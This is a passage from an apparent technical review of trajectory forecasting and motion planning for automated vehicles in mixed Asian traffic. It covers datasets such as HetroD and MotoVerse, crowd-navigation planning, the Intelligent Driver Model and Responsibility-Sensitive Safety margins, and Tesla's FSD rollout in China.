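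An overlapping team then added behaviour labels in *METEOR* (Chandra, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 1,250 one-minute dashcam videos from in and around Hyderabad. The videos show 16 kinds of moving road user, with up to 40 road users in a frame. Annotators marked overtaking, zigzagging, wrong-side driving and red-light running. When a pedestrian or other slow road user tried to cross, the annotators recorded "yield" if the approaching driver slowed down and "cutting" if someone interrupted the crossing. These labels show how people settled who went first, which a forecaster would otherwise have to infer from their movements.

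ACAR-Net, a network that locates people or vehicles in video and identifies what they are doing, scored a mean average precision of 6.1% on METEOR and 30.0% on AVA, a collection of film clips. The gap is weak evidence about mixed traffic, because AVA shows actors in clear view rather than vehicles on a road. Still, 6.1% is poor for a network trained on 1,000 of the Hyderabad videos, and it measures recognition of behaviour in progress, which is easier than forecasting it. METEOR lacks detailed lane maps and positions in a fixed frame of reference, so researchers cannot use it directly to train a forecaster such as MTR.

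### HetroD and the forecasting test in Taiwan

HetroD supplies both. Chen and colleagues flew drones 100 to 120 metres above three junctions with signals, two without, and a busy straight road. Software tracked every road user in view, and the team checked and corrected the results in two rounds. The 17.5 hours of video yielded 65,400 tracks. The team added lane maps and traffic-light states so that forecasting models designed for orderly traffic could run on the data. For the test, the team selected harder cases, such as road users who turned sharply or moved through dense groups.

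Chen and colleagues trained MTR separately on four datasets and tested each version on all four. SinD, like HetroD, was recorded by drones. It covers signalized junctions in China, where vulnerable road users make up 62% of the total. The table gives the Brier-FDE for each test. Figures on the diagonal are in-domain, meaning the training and test data come from the same source, and the rest are cross-domain.

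| Training data | Test on HetroD | Test on SinD | Test on Waymo | Test on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HetroD | 0.44 | 3.71 | 26.49 | 21.39 |
| SinD | 3.30 | 2.06 | 26.34 | 16.07 |
| Waymo (30% of its training data) | 6.71 | 4.26 | 2.28 | 4.01 |
| nuScenes | 6.76 | 5.14 | 10.43 | 2.95 |

The model trained on Waymo data had an error of 2.28 on that data and 6.71 on the HetroD data from Taiwan, where the locally trained model had an error of 0.44. The error of Wayformer, which has a different design, rose even more, from 2.20 to 10.75. Chen and colleagues found that models trained on Waymo data tended to project paths too far ahead in dense groups and missed small adjustments between neighbours.

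The errors also varied by type of road user. These figures come from a filtered set of cases, so even the HetroD model's scores are mostly above 0.44.

| Road user | Trained on Waymo | Trained on SinD | Trained on HetroD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3.64 | 2.55 | 0.83 |
| Two-wheelers | 8.69 | 4.63 | 1.16 |
| Pedestrians | 2.85 | 1.17 | 0.26 |

Two-wheelers were the hardest to forecast for all three models. Pedestrians had the lowest errors, largely because they move only a short distance in a few seconds. Chen and colleagues warn that pedestrians' intentions may still be harder to read than drivers'.

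### How much of the gap comes from mixed traffic

The difference between 6.71 and 0.44 reflects several factors besides whether the model had seen mixed traffic in training. One is familiarity with the locations. The 0.44 comes from a test at the same sites as the training data, where a model can learn which corners riders cut and where they queue. When Chen and colleagues tested MTR at HetroD sites it had not trained on, its error rose to 1.17. The time of day made almost no difference, as a model trained on rush-hour data scored 0.42 on recordings from late morning.

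Even 1.17 is far below 6.71, so most of the advantage of local training remained at the new junctions. But these junctions were also in Taiwan, and the same team had filmed them from a similar height and processed the footage with the same software. The result is good evidence that data from some Taiwanese junctions help at others, and weaker evidence that they would help in a city with different vehicles or customs.

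Forecasting errors also rise when a model is trained in one orderly place and tested in another. In *UniTraj*, Feng and colleagues converted the nuScenes, Waymo and Argoverse 2 datasets to a common format and tested forecasts for vehicles only. MTR, trained on nuScenes, had an error of 2.86 on nuScenes and 7.38 on Waymo. In a separate test on nuPlan, a dataset covering several cities, a smaller forecaster trained on Pittsburgh had an error of 2.4 there and 3.5 in Singapore. One trained on Singapore, where people drive on the left, had an error of 2.1 there and 4.9 in Pittsburgh. A rise from 2.28 to 6.71 is therefore not unusual enough to attribute to mixed traffic alone.

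The errors for each type of road user suggest that, for cars, the move to Taiwan was no worse than a move between American datasets, and that the exceptional errors were on two-wheelers. The Waymo-trained model's error on Taiwanese vehicles was 3.64. Feng and colleagues found an error of 3.63 when they tested a Waymo-trained MTR on vehicles in Argoverse 2, which is also American. The close match is partly luck, because the two experiments used different amounts of training data and selected their cases differently. MTR usually has separate sets of endpoints for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists but none for scooters, which may partly explain the errors on two-wheelers.

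The effect of the camera's viewpoint is harder to separate from that of the traffic. Recordings from cars, such as Waymo's, often contain broken tracks, which drone recordings largely avoid. SinD and HetroD are both drone recordings of mixed traffic, so either similarity could explain the SinD model's fairly low error of 3.30 on HetroD. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to viewpoint, because the gap remained large even when they gave MTR typical endpoints from the test location. Testing with drone recordings of orderly junctions, such as the German dataset inD, or with recordings from a car in Taiwan would better separate the two effects.

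Viewpoint probably also explains some of the poor results when models trained on HetroD or SinD were tested on Waymo data. The HetroD model had an error of 26.49, more than eleven times that of the model trained on Waymo, and the SinD model did almost as badly. Faster traffic in the Waymo data may also have contributed, since crowded junctions provide few examples of a car that covers 80 metres in six seconds.

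Training on mixed traffic did not make the models generally good at forecasting it either. On SinD, the HetroD model scored 3.71, only a little better than the Waymo model's 4.26, even though the HetroD dataset shares SinD's viewpoint and high proportion of vulnerable road users. More varied training data may help. When Feng and colleagues trained MTR on their three datasets together, its error on nuScenes fell from 2.86 to 2.27, and it did no worse on Waymo data. However, those datasets were all recorded from cars, and HetroD's results do not include a model trained on combined American and Taiwanese data.

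### Time to collision as a measure of risk

A two-metre error in predicting a scooter's position matters more when the scooter is about to cross the car's path than when it is riding away. Researchers often use time to collision to find the urgent cases. For a scooter directly behind a car, this time is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a scooter 10 metres back and travelling 5 metres per second faster than the car has a time to collision of two seconds.

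Mixed traffic needs a version that handles approaches from any direction. If r is the scooter's position relative to the car and v its relative velocity, both as vectors, the two come closest after

t = −(r · v) / |v|²

If a scooter 8 metres ahead of a car and 6 metres to its right crosses to the left at 3 metres per second, while the car moves forward at the same speed, the formula gives their closest approach after 42/18, or about 2.3, seconds. Their centres would then be 1.4 metres apart, and their bodies would probably touch. *VRUD* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure based on this closest approach to select encounters at two irregular junctions in Shenzhen. Its four hours of drone video contain 11,479 tracks of vulnerable road users and 1,939 of vehicles. A cut-off of 1.53 seconds yielded 4,002 scenes in which a vehicle interacted with several others.

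Chen and colleagues grouped their test cases by the shortest time to collision with a different type of road user. The Waymo-trained model had an error of 7.87 when that time was above four seconds and 8.51 when it was below two, a rise of 8%. For the HetroD-trained model, the error rose by 39%, from 0.90 to 1.25. Close encounters were thus harder to forecast, but for the imported model they mattered much less than whether the road user was on two wheels. (The cases in this breakdown appear to be harder overall than those in the breakdown by road user, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.)

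Time to collision assumes that both parties keep their present motion, which people negotiating for space rarely do. A rider aiming for a gap that is about to open can have a time to collision of one second without alarming anyone. For a scooter travelling half a metre to the side of a car at the same speed, the measure predicts no collision, although a small swerve would cause one. Wang and colleagues also found that the average time to collision rose as vulnerable road users became denser, perhaps because drivers were more cautious. Low values are therefore a reasonable way to find encounters worth studying, but counting them does not give the number of near misses.

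### Forecasting from a two-wheeler

Drone datasets show traffic from above, and most others show it from a car. *MotoVerse* (Paturkar, Gangisetty and Jawahar, 2026) shows it from two-wheelers in India fitted with a forward-facing camera. Sixteen riders covered about 700 kilometres, and the dataset contains 949 clips from their recordings, each showing a single manoeuvre, such as a left turn, a lane change or a stop. The clips are split by rider, so the 270 test clips come from four riders who do not appear in the training data.

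In one task, models had to name the rider's manoeuvre from the beginning of the clip. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after a model had seen the first fifth, the first half or all of the clip. The fine-tuned rows give results for models adapted with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, here about 0.3% of the total.

| Model | First fifth | First half | Whole clip |
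|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "left turn" | 30.7 | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| Best conventional video network at each stage | 51.1 | 53.3 | 58.5 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, no training on the task | 21.9 | 40.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, no training on the task | 28.5 | 30.0 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, fine-tuned | 46.3 | 67.8 | 80.7 |
| UniDriveVLA, no training on the task | 22.2 | 33.7 | 39.6 |
| UniDriveVLA, fine-tuned | 50.4 | 76.3 | 85.9 |

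The conventional networks, which had trained on the Indian clips, gave most of their correct answers early. Without such training, most vision-language models did little better than always making the same guess, and three of the four general-purpose ones gave one of the same one or two answers nearly every time. Cosmos-Reason2-8B, which NVIDIA had trained on driving data, did well only at recognising manoeuvres that were already complete, which is too late to warn a rider.

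Fine-tuning on 566 clips more than doubled both models' accuracy halfway through a clip. UniDriveVLA, which shares Qwen3-VL-2B's design but has extra training on driving, stayed 4 to 9 points ahead after fine-tuning. General driving experience therefore helped, but only when combined with local examples. Fine-tuning helped least early in the clip, when a warning would be most useful. After a fifth of the clip, neither model beat the best conventional network.

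Paturkar and colleagues also asked five people to name the manoeuvre after seeing half of each clip, and the five averaged 79%. That score is not directly comparable with the fine-tuned UniDriveVLA's 76.3%, because the people saw a sample of 50 clips balanced across the seven manoeuvres, which gave more weight to rare ones such as U-turns. The best conventional network scored 54% on the same sample.

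The other task is closer to what a car's forecaster does. Models used half a second of movement to predict where surrounding two-wheelers, cars, buses and trucks would appear in the image over the next 1.5 seconds. Assuming that nothing in the image would move gave an average error of 94.3 pixels in an image 960 pixels wide. SGNet, a conventional forecaster trained on the clips, reduced this to 51.8. Fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-VL-2B's error from 91.7 to 58.7 and UniDriveVLA's from 95.1 to 59.6, both still higher than SGNet's. The comparison favours SGNet somewhat, because it was trained on 21,805 examples and the other two were fine-tuned on 2,544.

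Clips in which road users often strayed from lanes had slightly lower errors than average on this task. The vehicles in them moved less across the image, and even assuming that they would not move gave lower errors than average. Errors were highest when the rider turned left, because the camera's rotation shifts everything in view. Over 1.5 seconds, camera motion therefore mattered more than the lack of lane discipline. The result might differ for longer forecasts, or for pedestrians and auto-rickshaws, which the annotators did not track.

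A much larger Indian collection also shows a benefit from local training. For *FactorJEPA*, Wanaskar, Jena and colleagues (2026) gathered about 1,000 hours of video from 22 cities, filmed from vehicles, on foot and from the air. They trained a simple classifier to use the output of each of ten existing image and video networks, left unchanged, to identify the type of motion in a clip. Accuracy ranged from 37.5% to 44.4%, compared with 19.5% for always choosing the most common answer. Networks that the team had adapted to the Indian footage reached 50.3% to 53.2%. This test measures how much information about motion a network retains, so it is only indirect evidence about forecasting.

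All of these tests compare forecasts with recorded movements, so even a perfect score would not show whether riders make room for a car that edges forward. Chen and colleagues found that rule-based planners had more at-fault collisions on HetroD than on nuPlan, but the riders in those simulations also followed their recorded paths whatever the car did.

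## Choosing a path and negotiating for space

A planner that treats its forecasts of other people's movements as fixed may find no safe path through a dense stream of scooters, even though a local driver would get through. Robotics researchers have studied this failure in crowds of pedestrians.

### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described the "freezing robot" problem, in which the planner classifies every path through a sufficiently complex crowd as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. One cause is that forecasts of people's positions become less certain at longer time horizons. A forecast might place a walker to within 20 centimetres one second ahead, but only to within two metres five seconds ahead. With twenty people in a room, the areas they might occupy soon cover the floor.

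Better forecasts shrink those areas, and much research has aimed at that. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that the robot can freeze even with perfect forecasts. A typical planner looks for the path r with the lowest expected cost:

cost(r) = ∫ c(r, m) p(m | z) dm

Here m is the movement of everyone else, z is what the robot has observed so far, and c is the length of the path plus penalties for collisions. The robot's path r appears in c but not in p, so the planner treats people's movements as unaffected by the robot's. With perfect forecasts, p assigns all its probability to one set of movements, and the robot has to fit into whatever space they leave. That space runs out as more people enter. Three friends walking abreast with 30 centimetres between them leave no gap for a robot half a metre wide, even if it predicts their paths perfectly. In reality they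 would probably move apart to let it through.

### Planning on cooperation

Trautman considered two ways to include the robot's path in the forecast. One is to predict how people will react to each path the robot might take. If the model assumes that people always give way, the planner can choose any path and expect them to clear it, and Trautman warned that this would produce an overaggressive and potentially dangerous robot. The other way, which Trautman adopted, treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and forecasts everyone together:

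p(r, m | z) = (1/Z) × ψ(r, m) × Π p(path_i | z_i)

The product on the right contains a separate forecast for each person and for the robot. ψ lowers the probability of any combination in which two paths come too close, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For each pair at each moment, ψ contains the factor 1 − α exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance between them, α sets the strength of the repulsion and h sets its range. With α at 0.99 and h at half a metre, the factor is 0.99 for two people 1.5 metres apart and 0.13 at 25 centimetres. In the most probable combination, everyone usually bends their path a little. The robot takes the first step of its path in that combination, observes the crowd again and recalculates.

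Some people will not make room, perhaps because they have not seen the robot. The robot initially assumes that they will cooperate, but as it approaches, its new observations outweigh that assumption, so it changes its forecast and steers around them.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues compared planners in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over 488 runs, the robot had to cross six metres of floor between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. A run counted as unsafe if an operator stopped the robot because it had come within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other. A planner that forecast people's movements independently of the robot's was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, often because it crept along the walls to avoid the crowd. The cooperative planner was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs. A simpler cooperative version,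 which assumed that each person had a single known destination, was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs.

These totals exaggerate the benefit, because the independent planner had a larger share of its runs in dense crowds. Based on its results in each density band, the cooperative planner would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs if it had faced the same mix of densities. That is half the independent planner's rate, compared with less than a third in the totals. Above 0.8 people per square metre, both planners failed consistently. A third planner, which drove straight ahead and slowed for anyone in the way, was always safe but made no progress above 0.55 people per square metre. The operator's presence near the robot probably influenced the crowd too.

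People also had to notice the robot before they could cooperate with it. Diners in denser crowds overlooked an early version with a laptop on top, so the team gave it a torso-sized frame, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

A car can test whether riders will cooperate, but it has less room for error. Creeping forward at 5 kilometres an hour, with a response time of half a second and braking of 4 metres per second squared, it can stop within about 0.9 metres. A rider approaching at 30 kilometres an hour, who takes a second to react and brakes equally hard, needs about 17 metres. The car can therefore edge out when the nearest approaching scooter is more than 17 metres away, and stop if the rider does not slow down. If scooters are 10 metres apart, the gap is never long enough. The car then has to rely on riders steering around it, and a rider who swerves may hit another.

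### Following a vehicle that changes every few seconds

Once a car is moving with the stream, its planner has to decide how much space to leave ahead. Many simulators and some planners use the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It calculates a vehicle's acceleration from its own speed v, the gap s to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed Δv:

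acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

The driver wants to reach speed v₀ and keep a gap of s*. That gap is the sum of a minimum distance s₀ for standing traffic, a time gap T multiplied by the speed, and an extra allowance when the driver is closing in on the vehicle ahead. The other parameters are the maximum acceleration a and the comfortable braking rate b. The braking term grows with the square of s*/s, where s is the actual gap, so it rises steeply once the actual gap is shorter than the desired one.

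Suppose a car is travelling at 30 kilometres an hour with a desired speed of 50, s₀ of 2 metres, T of 1.5 seconds and a of 1 metre per second squared. Its desired gap is 14.5 metres. If a scooter slips in 5 metres ahead at the same speed, the formula gives

1 × [1 − 0.13 − (14.5/5)²] ≈ −7.5 metres per second squared

The car brakes almost as hard as in an emergency stop, although the gap between it and the scooter is not shrinking. The braking would endanger a rider following the car more than the scooter endangered the car. *Self-Driven Particle Model for Mixed Traffic and Other Disordered Flows* (Kanagaraj and Treiber, 2018) notes that such cut-ins happen regularly in mixed traffic and calls the model's response to them unrealistically strong. The paper uses a variant that reacts less strongly.

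They also extended car-following to two dimensions and calibrated the model on recordings of traffic in an Indian city. A driver in the model responds fully to a vehicle directly ahead. If the vehicle is offset to the side, the response is multiplied by exp(−g/g₀), where g is the sideways gap between the two vehicles and g₀ is a chosen scale. With g₀ at 0.3 metres, a scooter that would pass the side of the car with 0.6 metres to spare contributes only 14% of the full braking term. In the example above, the term would fall from 8.4 to 1.1 and the car would hardly slow down.

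When braking, the simulated driver considers only the neighbour that demands the strongest response. If the model added up the effects of all neighbours, a truck behind several motorcycles riding side by side would brake too much. When steering, the driver considers every relevant neighbour. Kanagaraj and Treiber suggest that the model could control an automated vehicle in addition to simulating human drivers.

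Even among cars in a city, the one-dimensional model is only approximate. *Calibrating Car-Following Models on Urban Streets Using Naturalistic Driving Data* compared five models on 5,500 cases of car-following in Shanghai. The Intelligent Driver Model performed best, with a calibration error of 24%.

### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) sets limits that an automated car should respect whatever planner it uses, whereas the Intelligent Driver Model describes how people drive. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed RSS at Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance technology, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They accept that no car can avoid every collision, because others may drive into it, so they aim for a car that never causes one.

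RSS formalizes five rules. A car should not hit the vehicle ahead or cut in recklessly, and it should treat right of way as something that others give and it does not take. It should also be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another. For the first rule, the minimum distance behind another vehicle travelling in the same direction is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

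Here v_r is the speed of the following car and v_f is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The formula covers the worst reasonable case, in which the vehicle ahead brakes at b_max while the following car accelerates at rate a for its response time ρ and then brakes at b_min. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

If one vehicle follows another at 30 kilometres an hour (8.33 metres per second) and the one ahead brakes hard at 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance between them is about 11 metres. This assumes that the follower accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes gently at 4 metres per second squared. The follower covers 4.17 + 0.25 metres during its response and 10.89 metres while braking, and the vehicle ahead covers 4.34 metres before it stops, so the distance needed is 4.17 + 0.25 + 10.89 − 4.34 metres.

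A scooter is about 2 metres long, so it can easily enter an 11-metre gap in dense traffic. If it takes the middle of the gap at the same speed as the car behind, it leaves the car with 4.5 metres. If the car applied the same rule to the scooter, it would have to brake at 4 metres per second squared until the distance was safe again, by which time it would have slowed to about 22 kilometres an hour. To return to 30, it would have to open another 11-metre gap, which another scooter could enter. Each step is safe for the car, but it keeps falling further behind, and its repeated braking endangers anyone following.

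Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated the general problem, concluding that a car that changes lane only if nobody else has to adjust would block traffic in most societies. They want regulators to set their parameters, which represent assumptions about what other road users can reasonably be expected to do.

### What smaller margins gain and risk

Suppose a developer shortens the response time to 0.3 seconds, reduces the assumed acceleration to 1 metre per second squared and sets both braking rates to 6 metres per second squared. The minimum distance at 30 kilometres an hour falls from 11 metres to 3, which leaves little room for a scooter to enter. But if the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 instead of the assumed 6, then in the worst case the formula allows for the follower, the car would hit the stopped vehicle, which could be a scooter with an unprotected rider, at about 15 kilometres an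 hour.

The right values also change with road conditions. If dust or rain reduces the car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s² while the vehicle ahead can still brake at 8 m/s², the distance needed in the original example rises from 11 to 14.6 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) identifies such variability as a major obstacle to making RSS both provably safe and permissive enough to be useful.

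*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as a "culturally sensitive balance" between safety and usefulness, which developers can tune to where the car will drive. In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2022), Hassanin, Wang and colleagues in Shanghai tried to make RSS less conservative without making it less safe. They replaced the assumed maximum acceleration with the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier, and added a small gap for standing traffic. For a car at a steady 30 kilometres an hour, the first change would cut the distance in the worked example from 11 metres to 8.5, before adding the gap for standing traffic.

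Hassanin and colleagues tested both versions on 6,146 recorded cases of car-following on freeways, including 223 near-crashes. The modified version gave higher average speeds and shorter gaps. RSS made at least 80% of the human drivers' near-crashes less severe. With one of two controllers, the modified version raised the average shortest time to collision in most near-crashes from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds. This suggests the original margins can shrink somewhat on a Chinese freeway, but it provides little guidance for a street full of scooters, where the main problem is vehicles arriving from the side.

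Copying average local behaviour would not solve the problem. *VLM-CASE* (2026) reviews calibration studies and concludes that parameters matched to average human driving may be too lax in bad conditions and too cautious in normal ones. In a city where riders routinely follow half a second behind the vehicle ahead, the average also includes habits that contribute to crashes. A developer could reasonably adopt local expectations about who goes first while leaving more space than local drivers do, but in dense traffic scooters will move into that space.

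Some of the difficulty comes from the structure of the rules. RSS measures sideways positions and movements relative to lanes, but lanes give little information where riders ignore them. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, defines the proper response to a braking vehicle ahead as braking comfortably after a short response time. In mixed traffic, however, a small sideways movement often resolves the conflict without braking.

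### Rule-based planners in Taiwanese traffic

HetroD, the drone dataset from Taiwan, also tests planners in closed loop, meaning in a simulation where the planner's actions change where its vehicle goes next. Chen and colleagues substituted two planners for recorded vehicles in 4,420 scenarios. One used the Intelligent Driver Model, and the other was PDM-Closed, from *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). PDM-Closed generates several candidate paths along the centre of the lane, sets their speeds with the Intelligent Driver Model, simulates each one briefly and drives the one with the best score.

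The table compares the results with those on nuPlan. Higher is better in every row except the last.

| Measure | Intelligent Driver Model, nuPlan | Intelligent Driver Model, HetroD | PDM-Closed, nuPlan | PDM-Closed, HetroD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Progress | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Time to collision within limits | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Comfort | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
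| At-fault collision rate | 0.016 | 0.074 | 0.006 | 0.040 |

The at-fault collision rate rose more than fourfold for the Intelligent Driver Model and more than sixfold for PDM-Closed. Both planners also made less progress. Their time-to-collision scores hardly changed, which suggests that this measure is unreliable in mixed traffic.

Side contacts with two-wheelers and pedestrians occurred at a rate of 0.031 for the Intelligent Driver Model (42% of its at-fault collisions) and 0.022 for PDM-Closed (55%). Frontal contacts with the same road users were much rarer, at 0.008 and 0.004. This fits the planners' design, because the Intelligent Driver Model reacts only to the vehicle ahead and PDM-Closed builds on it. Chen and colleagues show PDM-Closed failing on a busy straight road, on a narrow street, in a left turn across oncoming riders and in a right turn with riders alongside.

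The comparison is limited because all other road users repeated their recorded movements. A scooter whose rider would have braked or swerved in reality rode into the car instead. This probably inflates the collision rate more in Taiwan than on nuPlan, because dense traffic depends on constant small adjustments. Replay also can't test negotiation, because recorded riders don't respond when the car edges forward. *nuPlan-R* (2025) addresses this for nuPlan's scenes by adding simulated road users who react. A similar test for Taiwan would need a realistic model of how scooter riders respond to a car.

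As in their forecasting test, Chen and colleagues used difficult cases from HetroD, so part of the rise in collisions may reflect the choice of scenarios rather than Taiwanese traffic in general. They switched off the penalty for leaving the road because both planners follow lane centres so rigidly that these violations would have dominated the results on narrow streets. The overall scores are therefore higher than they would otherwise be, but the collision rates are a separate measure. Both planners follow hand-written rules, so the results do not show how a learned planner would perform.

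### Whether learned planners do better

A planner trained on human driving could in principle learn how local drivers claim a gap. Tests on other kinds of roads suggest this is harder than copying those drivers' paths. In the nuPlan competition described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), planners with learned components did well in open-loop tests, which compare a planned path with the one a human driver took. The best planner in closed-loop tests, where the planner has to drive, was mostly rule-based. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* likewise found that planners trained to imitate human paths did badly in closed-loop tests.

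*WorldOcc* (2026) reports the same gap. A simple network called Ego-MLP had an average open-loop error of only 0.36 metres, close to the best, but scored 0.183 in closed-loop simulation, where a reference that followed the human driver's recorded path scored 0.864. The reference's score fell to 0.804 when the surrounding traffic behaved differently from the recording, and to 0.753 when the traffic was adversarial. In one scene, the human path was safe in the recorded traffic but led to a collision in both alternatives. A path that worked for a local driver was safe partly because of how others responded to it, and a planner that copies only the path may not get the same response.

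Road works partly resemble mixed traffic because the mapped lanes no longer show where vehicles can go. *Dash2Sim* (2026) reconstructed work zones from dashboard videos and tested several planners in closed loop. Among the purely learned planners, PlanTF made little progress, and Diffusion Planner drove aggressively and crashed often. PDM-Closed was safe but very conservative, and it beat all the purely learned planners by 20 to 35 points when the other traffic did not react. A version of Pluto that combines a learned planner with rule-based safety checks performed best overall. Work zones have unusual layouts but no streams of scooters, and PDM-Closed's collisions in Taiwan suggest that its caution would not carry over to mixed traffic.

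A single score can also hide whether a planner is cautious or assertive, which an operator in a crowded city would want to know. In the simulated highway work zones of *WorkIng* (2026), two learned planners had driving scores only 0.02 apart, but one got further along its routes by driving more aggressively, while the other, VAD-Tiny, committed proportionally fewer infractions.

Better planning can improve both progress and safety. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the learned planner VAD unchanged and adds a control layer that adjusts its path, weighing progress along the route against conflicts with the predicted movements of other road users. If no candidate path is acceptable, the car follows the centre line of its route. Another rule limits its speed according to the distance ahead. On 220 simulated routes, average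 route completion rose from 55.7% to 71.5%, while collisions fell from 117 to 97. Evidently, much of the original planner's caution had not made it safer. But 97 collisions are still far too many for a car without a supervising driver, and following the centre line would be less useful on a street where riders fill the whole width of the road.

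## Driver assistance under local traffic rules in China and India

Some private cars already plan their own path through Asian city traffic, with a human in the driver's seat to correct them. These systems are classed as driver assistance (Level 2), so the human is responsible for any fine or crash. Tesla's system, sold in the United States as Full Self-Driving (FSD), is an unusually clear example of one moved from one kind of traffic to another. Tesla developed it mainly on American roads and first released it for Chinese city streets without training it on recordings from its cars in China.

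### Unknown rules, unread signs and informal norms

A system can fail under local traffic rules because it lacks a rule, because it cannot read the sign that puts a rule into force, or because local drivers don't follow the law.

Many Chinese junctions have a turn-waiting area, a marked space beyond the stop line. Drivers turning left move into it when the light for straight-ahead traffic turns green, then wait there for their own signal. A system without this rule stays behind the stop line even if it detects the markings. The same marking can also have different meanings in different countries. In much of the United States, a single solid white line discourages lane changes without forbidding them, but in China crossing one is an offence.

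Driver assistance software also has to read signs to determine which lanes the car may use at a given time. Some Chinese bus lanes are closed to cars only at certain hours, so the software has to find the posted hours, read them and compare them with the clock. In variable lanes, the permitted direction changes during the day, and the software has to read it correctly from a sign or display.

Informal norms cause trouble even for a car programmed with every traffic rule and able to detect every sign. Chinese law requires drivers to stop for pedestrians on a crossing. If people cross in a steady stream, a car that waits for the crossing to empty may miss its green light while local drivers edge through.

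The same mistake can have more than one cause. Suppose a car enters a bus lane at eight in the morning, when the lane is closed to it. An engineer could repeat the drive after giving the car the lane's hours from a map. If the car now stays out, it had failed to read the sign. If it still enters, it either lacks the rule or gives the rule too little weight against making progress. GeoDrive-Bench used a similar method, giving vision-language models the relevant Japanese traffic rule.

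### Tesla's limited release in 2025

Tesla began selling the software package in China in 2019, but for years owners could use it only for tasks such as changing lanes on highways. On 25 February 2025, Tesla sent some owners an update for city streets. The update could choose lanes by speed and route, detect traffic lights and decide whether to turn, according to The Star's *Tesla updates autopilot software in China* (2025). A person with direct knowledge said it did less than the American version because Tesla had not trained it enough on Chinese roads and traffic rules.

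China's data laws had kept Tesla from training on data from its 2 million cars there (Reuters, 2025, *Tesla halts driving-assistance software trial in China, pending approval*). In the United States, local training lets the system drive well even when the navigation map is wrong or out of date. A system without that training probably depends more on the map. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors in January 2025 that the company was instead training on internet videos of Chinese streets (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk’s dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China*). Such videos show what a junction looks like, but they seldom record the driver's steering and braking.

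On the same call, Musk said bus lanes were one of the biggest challenges in China, because a car that enters one at the wrong hour gets "an automatic ticket instantly". Fines followed the release within days. According to Electrek's *Tesla drivers are racking up fines using FSD in China*, one owner reported seven fines from a single drive in which the car used bicycle lanes and made illegal manoeuvres. Automotive World identifies the driver as the car blogger Chen Zhen and adds that the car crossed solid lines and drove straight on from turning lanes. Many livestreamers also counted offences and the licence points they would have lost, but those tallies are not police fines. Drivers also praised how natural the driving felt. The system also reportedly mistook red balloons for traffic lights, a recognition error that could have happened anywhere.

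Some testers compared Tesla's system with others on sale in China. Automotive World reports results from Shine, a state-owned news outlet in Shanghai. CarNewsChina's *Comparison of Tesla “FSD” in China with ADAS systems* describes two long livestreams.

| Test | Tesla | Other cars |
|---|---|---|
| Shine, traffic violations | 34 | Li Auto L7: 14; Aito M9: 14 |
| Shine, driver interventions | 24 | Li Auto L7: 9; Aito M9: 12 |
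| Livestream of over three hours, takeovers | 16 | Li Auto L9: 10 |
| Livestream of an hour and a half, takeovers | 9 | Smart #5: 5 |

Each comparison is weak evidence by itself because the counts are small and drivers differ in how soon they take over. If two equally good systems shared 26 takeovers at random, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 10 would occur about a third of the time. But Tesla did worse in all three tests, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Li Auto and Aito had no comparable barrier to local data, yet their cars still committed 14 violations each in Shine's test, so access to that data had not made them follow traffic rules reliably.

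Owners were still divided a year later, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Some said the system drove like a human, while others posted tickets for straddling lanes, running red lights and entering bicycle lanes.

### What Tesla launched in May and December 2026

On 21 May 2026, Tesla posted on X that "FSD Supervised" was available in ten markets, including China. Qi reported this as a launch with regulators' approval (*Tesla's FSD launch in China heats up competition with domestic EV makers*). But Dnistran reported the same day that some owners in China could not find the feature in their cars (*Tesla Says FSD Is Finally Live In China*). Sources told Ma that the post referred to the inferior version some drivers already had, not the newer V14 (*Tesla's full-blown FSD version not available in China*, 2026). Five days later, Internet Info Agency cited sources close to Tesla who said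 the feature was in limited testing and had not been publicly released (*Tesla's Supervised FSD Undergoing Limited Gray-Scale Testing in China*, 2026).

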